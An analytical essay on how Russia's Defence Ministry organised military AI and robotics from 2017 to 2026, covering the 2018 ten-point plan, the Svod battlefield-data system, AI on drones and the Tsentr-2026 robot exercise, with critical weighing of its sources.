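The war in Ukraine was a much harder test for Russia's military robots than Syria had been. In August 2024 Colonel Vasily Yelistratov, who headed the Russian Defence Ministry's directorate for AI technology, said that soldiers in Ukraine had used every robot on display at that year's Army forum, and that makers had then adapted the machines to real combat. He also conceded that jamming made remote-controlled systems not effective enough, and said that developers were turning to AI to make them autonomous. Both statements are in the ministry's *ARMY 2024 Forum shows robotics adapted to real combat conditions* (2024).

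The claim about "every robot" is sweeping, was made for an arms fair, and has no independent support. The admission about jamming is more believable because it is awkward for an official showing off remote-controlled robots, although an AI chief also has an interest in arguing that remote control isn't enough. The admission also matches the Uran-9's performance in Syria, where its link with its operator was among the things that failed.

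### Who commands the unmanned systems troops?

In November 2025 Russia officially created a separate military branch, the unmanned systems troops. On 5 August 2026 Putin chose Colonel General Denis Lyamin to lead it, according to the Russian state television report *Путин назначил Дениса Лямина командующим беспилотными войсками* (Vesti, 2026). Lyamin had been chief of staff of the "Center" group of forces in Ukraine. Putin said he expected Lyamin to finish forming the branch, so it was still incomplete nine months after its official creation.

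Lyamin took up the post later that month under an order from Belousov, as Vesti reported on 21 August. Vesti's first report calls him commander of the troops, the ministry calls him their head, and Российская газета calls him head of the Directorate of Unmanned Systems Troops. It isn't clear how that directorate relates to the General Staff's directorate for unmanned aircraft, which existed in 2024, or whether Lyamin reports to Gerasimov day to day.

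The president and the defense minister made the documented decisions about Lyamin's post, and a defense minister had approved the center and the 2025 program. There is no published order or decision by Gerasimov or the General Staff on any of these matters. Gerasimov's officers may have drafted some of the papers or set the requirements behind them, but such work would normally be secret.

### The report to Putin in October 2026

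On 2 October 2026 Putin watched part of the Tsentr-2026 exercise at the Chebarkul range in the Urals, where the commander of the Ground Forces, Andrei Mordvichev, explained to him what the troops were doing. "A whole tactic for using these robotic platforms has already been developed," Mordvichev said in a video that the Kremlin released, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВС России выработали тактику применения роботизированных платформ* (2026). The Russian news site Infox noted in *В Вооружённых Силах России разработали тактику использования роботизированных комплексов* (2026) that he made no details of the tactic public.

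The exercise itself gives a better idea of what he may have meant. A group of uncrewed armored vehicles supported the assault troops, stopping briefly to fire, according to Российская газета's *В учениях "Центр-2026" прорыв обеспечила безэкипажная бронегруппа* (2026). The group included remote-controlled T-90M tanks and the Shturm, a heavy assault robot for urban combat. Smaller robots called Depesha carried ammunition and food, scouted and laid mines. Vesti adds that airborne troops parachuted two kinds of ground robot, the Omich-2 and the Kuryer, for the first time.

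This looks rather like Dul'nev's plan from 2017, with heavy machines at the front and lighter ones for carrying and scouting. The newspaper calls some of the vehicles autonomous but also reports that crews controlled the whole group from a safe place with joysticks, video goggles and tablets. Its information came partly from a manufacturer, and the army staged the battle. A radio link that works at Chebarkul, even one designed to resist jamming, may not work against Ukrainian jammers.

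Belousov and his deputy, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, also reported to Putin on the exercise. Российская газета's account of the visit doesn't mention Gerasimov, though he may have been there or helped plan the exercise. The officer who publicly told the president about robot tactics was the Ground Forces commander, whose service has to use them.

### What Ukraine was doing at the same time

Ukrainian forces were using far more ground robots than the 60 or so systems at Tsentr-2026. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukrainian uncrewed vehicles broke into Russian lines, disrupted the defense and cleared the way for infantry. The operation closely resembled the assault Russian theorists had described nine years earlier.

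The Ukrainian commander Oleksandr Syrskyi said in October 2026 that Russia was testing robots built like animals, which could change how the two sides fight, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus in *РФ випробовує твариноподібних роботів* (2026). An opponent's warning is weak evidence of how well the machines work, but it suggests that Russia was still experimenting with new types.

The following month Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions with no soldiers alongside them. Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, for the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, that Russian drones stopped the attack. He expected the defeat to matter little because Ukraine was building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Russia has published no comparable production figure. It had spent longer learning to use drones than any other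 unmanned machine.

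## How was military AI organized after Putin's 2017 remark?

Putin's best-known statement about AI, made in 2017, gave the Defense Ministry no specific task. About six months later, the ministry held its first AI conference, and its officials then released a ten-point plan that gave much of the work to civilian scientists. By 2026, Defense Minister Andrei Belousov and one of his deputies were publicly leading the military's AI work. The General Staff hardly appears in public accounts of these efforts.

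### A remark to schoolchildren

Putin made the remark on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, at a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl. The lesson was about choosing a career, and more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online, according to Kremlin.ru's *[Putin at] National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). It included videos about icebreakers, a space launch center and telemedicine.

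Putin told the teenagers that AI was the future of all humankind and brought huge opportunities, but also threats that were hard to predict. He said that whoever took the lead in AI would "become the ruler of the world", in Dougherty and Jay's translation (*Russia Tries to Get Smart about Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). According to AP's *Putin* (2017), he also said that nobody should gain a monopoly on AI and promised that Russia would share its know-how with other countries. He predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender, according to AAP's *Putin* (2017).

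Many people abroad took the remark as the start of an arms race. In *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, Meyer (2017) reported in Fortune that Putin had declared control of AI crucial to global power. Some observers guessed he was hinting at secret Russian breakthroughs. In January 2018, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt said he was very concerned because Russian and Chinese leaders had recognized AI's military value.

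Samuel Bendett saw the remark as closer to an admission of weakness. He thought Putin was recognizing Russia's place in the race and the need for the government, companies and the military to gather the resources to stay in it. Bendett's *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (2018) put annual Russian investment in AI at probably about 700 million rubles, or $12.5 million. Dougherty and Jay compare a similar figure with the roughly $7.4 billion that the Pentagon budgeted for AI and related fields in 2017. The gap was enormous on any count, though this comparison exaggerates it because the Pentagon figure includes big data and cloud computing.

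Bendett's reading fits the rest of the event better. In his opening remarks, Putin spoke of countries with larger populations and more advanced technology, and said that Russia had to make qualitative advances to keep its sovereignty. His warning about a monopoly also makes most sense if he thought another country might gain one first. But his prediction about drones shows that he had war in mind, so the two readings overlap.

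Russian military AI work also predates the remark. By April 2018 the United Instrument-Making Corporation, a military-related manufacturer, had been leading a project on AI and data analysis for three years, with the Academy of Sciences, universities and more than 30 private companies. According to Bendett, the work became more urgent after September 2017.

### Who ran the March 2018 conference?

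The Defense Ministry, the Ministry of Education and Science, and the Russian Academy of Sciences, the country's main civilian research body, organized the conference. It brought together Russian and foreign developers and users of AI to assess the state of the field and work out how Russia's scientists and companies could compete. Bendett (2018), in *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI*, summarized the thinking as an attempt to compete through better organization, since Russia could not outspend its competitors.

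Sergei Shoigu, then defense minister, called on civilian and military designers to work together on AI to counter threats to Russia's technological and economic security. Yuri Borisov, then a deputy defense minister, said AI would help Russia prevail in cyberspace and win information wars. Bendett (2019), in *Russia*, mistakenly calls Borisov a former defense minister.

Neither Bendett nor Dougherty and Jay mention Gerasimov or any other General Staff officer at the conference, but they name so few participants that officers may well have attended. The published excerpts of Gerasimov's speech that month contain no request for AI research.

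The Advanced Research Foundation proposed that the Defense Ministry standardize AI work along four lines: image recognition, speech recognition, control of autonomous military systems, and information support throughout a weapon's life cycle. The ministry's directorate for research and advanced technologies was to choose the winners of a competition for robot designers, with particular attention to machine vision and machine learning.

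### The ten-point plan

The plan was a list of recommendations, and Bendett noted that it was not yet an official roadmap. Under several of them, an organization would only consider an idea or prepare a proposal. The table below groups the recommendations by purpose, with the plan's own numbering in the second column.

| Purpose | Recommendation | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|
| Build research bodies | 1. Consider a consortium on AI and big data | Academy of Sciences, with the defense, education and industry ministries |
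| | 2. Set up a fund of algorithms and programs, to provide expertise on automated systems | Academy of Sciences, with the same three ministries |
| | 4. Create an AI laboratory at Era | Defense Ministry, with the federal agency for scientific organizations, Moscow State University and a research center |
| | 5. Propose a national AI center | Academy of Sciences and Advanced Research Foundation |
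| Train people | 3. Propose a state system for training and retraining specialists | Education ministry, with the Academy of Sciences and Defense Ministry |
| Study AI and its effect on war | 6. Monitor AI trends and foreign research | Defense Ministry, education ministry and Academy of Sciences |
| | 7. Hold war games on AI | Defense Ministry |
| Check the technology | 8. Propose a system for assessing whether AI meets requirements | Advanced Research Foundation, with the Academy of Sciences, education ministry and federal agency |
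| Keep the discussion going | 9. Discuss the proposals at two military forums in August 2018 | All interested federal bodies |
| | 10. Hold an AI conference every year | Defense Ministry, education ministry and Academy of Sciences |

Seven of the ten points name the Defense Ministry, but it was to act alone only on the war games. The national center and the system for checking AI, which could have given the ministry a lot of control over the field, went to the Academy and the foundation. Private companies got no concrete role, even though Shoigu had called for cooperation with them. This fits the top-down model of innovation that Bendett and colleagues later described.

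Bendett's ten-point list doesn't name the General Staff, but it is an English summary and may leave out departments named in the Russian text. A task for "the Defense Ministry" could also have gone to the General Staff, which is part of the ministry.

The war games are the activity most likely to have involved the General Staff. They were to cover many scenarios and examine how AI would change military operations at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. For example, officers might play the same battle twice, giving one side an AI tool only in the second game. At the tactical level, the tool might pick out vehicles in a drone's video for a company commander. At the operational level, an army headquarters might use a different tool to decide where to send its reserves. Strategic games might examine whether faster warnings push leaders into faster decisions. The General Staff plans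 operations at the higher levels and has its own institutes for studying future war, so its officers would have been an obvious choice to design such games, though it is only a guess that they did.

### What happened to the plan?

The laboratory had the quickest start because its site was already under construction. Era, the ministry's research campus at Anapa on the Black Sea, was due to open in September 2018 and be complete by 2020. By July 2018 the military was sending soldiers there from its science and technology detachments. Dougherty and Jay describe plans for more than 2,000 young military scientists to work in eight fields, including AI, robotics and supercomputing.

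Michael Kofman of CNA doubted that a military town would attract the current generation of developers or was a good place to produce advances. Russia had already tried something similar at Skolkovo, a civilian technology campus near Moscow, with poor results despite strong support from the president. Sending soldiers to Era fills the laboratories but does not attract people who could work elsewhere.

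The national center had made less visible progress. In January 2019, Bendett still listed it among the suggestions from March 2018. By then the government was drafting a separate national AI roadmap, which seemed to be a civilian effort. Those writing it included universities, the nuclear company Rosatom and the country's largest mobile operator. The Defense Ministry was not publicly among them, though the Academy of Sciences and the Advanced Research Foundation took part in both efforts.

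The civilian program also had funding. The October 2018 version of the wider plan for digital technologies appeared to set aside about $719 million for 2019–2021, across research centers, products and technologies close to readiness. Bendett compares this with an earlier government plan to spend 28 billion rubles by 2020 and concludes that spending nearly doubled. In April 2018, however, he had described 28 billion rubles as the *private* investment expected by 2020. Both 28-billion-ruble figures may be the same forecast, so his conclusion is shaky.

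In February 2019 Putin ordered a national AI strategy by 15 June. Bendett (2019), in *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15*, thought the strategy might build on the ten-point plan. The order followed ideas from the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a government body, and the work also drew on Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Civilian organizations were taking over the national part of the program, including the training and research centers that the Defense Ministry had helped put on the agenda.

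The war games and the annual conference are harder to trace. Bendett's 2019 articles report neither a game nor a second conference, but games about future operations would normally be secret, and his March 2019 article came out only a year after the first conference.

The ministry eventually set up a directorate for AI technology, which Colonel Yelistratov headed in August 2024. At that year's Army forum, he spoke about robots and their makers and did not describe the directorate as part of the General Staff.

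### How much weight can Bendett's evidence bear?

Most of what English-speaking readers know about these plans comes from Bendett and his colleagues at CNA. They work mainly from Russian-language public sources, such as ministry announcements, state media, military journals and interviews with manufacturers. CNA's 2021 publication on AI in Russia, for example, based its account of drone units on a Russian journalist's article. Such sources are useful for finding out which organizations exist and what they have promised, but they are poor evidence of how well a secret system works.

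Bendett's April 2018 survey includes several claims about AI in Russian weapons. The Su-35 fighter reportedly had AI that matched weapons to targets. Russian experts described the Bylina electronic warfare system as close to "an actual artificial intelligence system". The arms maker Kalashnikov announced drones that would identify targets and make decisions on their own. These claims came from people with a reason to make the weapons sound advanced, and many automated weapons could fit such descriptions without using machine learning.

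Bendett was skeptical of the claims. He concluded that Russia was well behind the United States and China in funding, infrastructure and results, and that Western militaries had no need for immediate alarm. He saw electronic warfare as a possible exception because Russian units in Syria, eastern Ukraine and Crimea were recording the signals of American and other Western aircraft, ships and missiles, which machine-learning systems could learn from. The argument is sensible because a large collection of real signals is hard for others to copy, but he cited no test showing that the software had improved.

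He is less reliable on who did what. In July 2018 he wrote that ministry officials released the ten-point plan after a conference that the education ministry had helped organize. In March 2019 he wrote that the Defense Ministry, the Academy of Sciences and the Advanced Research Foundation had assembled the plan, and he did not mention the education ministry. Both accounts could be true, since the education ministry could have helped organize the conference without helping to write the plan. Still, his summaries are weak evidence of whether a particular department, such as the General Staff, was involved.

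The 2018 survey also covers human control, on which Gerasimov's position is unknown. Russia's official position was the "inadmissibility of loss of meaningful human control", and Bendett thought the debate was moving toward a human role in every lethal decision. Russian specialists worried that AI-driven machines might behave unpredictably or that an enemy might hack them and turn them against Russian troops.

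### Belousov's digital program

By 2026 AI was part of a much larger effort to digitize the armed forces. Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defense minister for digital and technological development, oversees it. The defense minister has approved a ten-year plan for the ministry's digital transformation, according to Коммерсантъ's *Минобороны займется критичными для армии IT-разработками* (2026). Shcherbinin told the newspaper that the ministry used to leave new software entirely to the arms industry and now wanted to write the most important programs itself.

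In July 2026 he told the ministry's leadership that its central military bodies had appointed deputy heads for digital transformation, Российская газета reported. The ministry had also approved concepts for individual services and branches of the forces. These steps toward using AI show who was responsible, but not that any AI system worked.

Some of the AI already in use was for office work. Khomyakov (2026), in *Russia’s Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption*, reports that more than 2,000 people in over 35 central military bodies could use a reference system powered by a large language model. Another platform, with more than 1,400 users, had several AI agents that worked together and could draft regulations and make presentations. Both systems could handle restricted documents. The reference system averaged fewer than 60 users per body, so it had not reached most headquarters staff.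 Some of its users may well work in the General Staff, which is a central military body.

According to a November 2026 RIA Novosti report, Shcherbinin also said that AI for making battlefield decisions was entering the forces and was partly in combat trials. "Making decisions" could mean anything from ranking possible targets for an officer to choosing one automatically.

### Svod

The most important of the new systems is Svod, a set of digital services that gives troops a shared picture of the battlefield. Belousov announced in August 2025 that testing was beginning. In December he presented the system at the ministry's annual meeting and promised that officers from platoon level up would work in one secure network on trusted devices. TASS's *Svod system data can be used to train military AIs* reports that they would get maps, weather reports, satellite images, and data on the air and ground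 situation in real time.

He wanted Svod in every group of forces by September 2026. In Коммерсантъ's *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства* (2026), Shcherbinin said that the ministry had met the deadline and that all six groups were using Svod's services "to some extent". That is a weak standard, since a group could meet it by using one service at a few headquarters. Shcherbinin acknowledged that the ministry still had to add users, train instructors and extend the system to more levels of command.

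Svod passes information between units and up and down the chain of command, and ordinary soldiers can use it as well as commanders. Shcherbinin insisted that it is not an automated command system. In July, however, Major General Konstantin Nechaev, who commands the "Center" group in Ukraine, told Belousov that Svod had made it possible to organize automated fire against the enemy, according to Российская газета. He added that everyone in the units using it spoke well of it.

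The two officials may have been describing different parts of the same process. If a drone crew finds a gun, Svod can pass its position to an artillery unit without anyone reading out coordinates over the radio, and the artillery commander can still decide whether to fire. This would speed up one step of the reconnaissance-strike cycle that Gerasimov wanted to shorten in 2018. However, Nechaev gave Belousov no before-and-after times, and unanimous praise in a report to a minister is weak evidence.

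His group had been using the system for ten months, which matches the trial that Belousov had scheduled to start in September 2025. In June 2026 the Ukrainian channel 24 Канал, citing the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, reported that Russia was testing a new battle-management system and was due to deploy it by autumn. The timing fits Svod, but the description could also fit a separate command system.

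Svod uses AI to process satellite data, aerial photographs and reconnaissance reports, according to Российская газета. Its longer-term value for AI may be its data. Shcherbinin said the system stores everything it receives and generates, and that the ministry can use this to train military neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. For instance, a program could learn to recognize a camouflaged gun from thousands of drone images that soldiers have already labeled.

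The distinction between Svod and an automated command system may also matter for the General Staff, because the Staff's clearest legal responsibility in this area is automated control of the forces. Belousov set Svod's deadline, Shcherbinin reported on it, and a field commander reported on its use. None of the three is on record as crediting Gerasimov with the system. He may have helped write the requirements, and as commander of the war in Ukraine he is responsible for the groups of forces that use it.

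### AI in drones and air defense

Belousov gave his clearest account of AI in weapons in June 2026, when he told Russian war correspondents that drones used it mainly to recognize and lock on to targets and to navigate. RIA Novosti reported that he also called military AI one of the ministry's priority projects.

Both uses help against jamming. A small attack drone normally depends on a video link to its pilot and often on satellite navigation. If jamming cuts the link during the last few hundred meters, the drone may miss unless it has automatic target lock, which can keep following the vehicle the pilot selected because an onboard computer compares each new image with the last. Navigation software can compare the ground below with stored images to work out where the drone is. In both cases a person may still have chosen the target, so an "AI drone" doesn't necessarily decide whom to attack.

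Belousov said the ministry was collecting training data for the networks through a hardware and software system called DC, for use in all groups of forces. In October 2026 the ministry also launched a platform where drone developers can train neural networks on material from combat, according to Lenta.ru's *Эксперт в области БПЛА предрек жесткие удары по Украине благодаря обучению нейросетей* (2026). The platform gives companies footage of real targets in battle, which they could hardly produce on a test range.

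Air defense was one of seven projects that the ministry had to complete by the end of the year. Belousov planned to work with at least one civilian company and expected a result by November, according to Vesti. Khomyakov's summary of Shcherbinin's November progress report doesn't mention air defense, so it is unclear whether the project produced a result by then. Belousov presented all this work as the ministry's and assigned none of it to the General Staff.

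In September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in putting AI on combat drones. According to RT, he pointed to two autonomous models, the V2U and a new Molniya, and said that Russian systems could recognize a soldier by the presence of a weapon. Ukraine was not yet using that technology on a large scale.

Beskrestnov is an official who was praising an enemy's weapons in wartime, which makes him more believable than a minister praising his own country's. But he may also have wanted to push his own government to move faster. The statement also reached Russian readers through outlets with an interest in repeating it, including Lenta.ru, which took it from a Telegram channel. If he was right that the technology can recognize armed people, it could let a drone find human targets after losing contact with its operator,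 which would be hard to reconcile with Russia's 2018 position on human control.

A Ukrainian report the following month supports part of what Beskrestnov said. According to DSnews.ua's *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект* (2026), Russian forces were using AI to recognize targets and plan drone routes, so AI-equipped Russian drones were in use, not just promised by the ministry. The report, citing Ukraine's air force, adds that Ukraine was also using AI, including in automated gun turrets. Whether Russia leads is harder to establish, because Beskrestnov was comparing how widely the two sides use the technology, and testing that would require production and hit figures from both.
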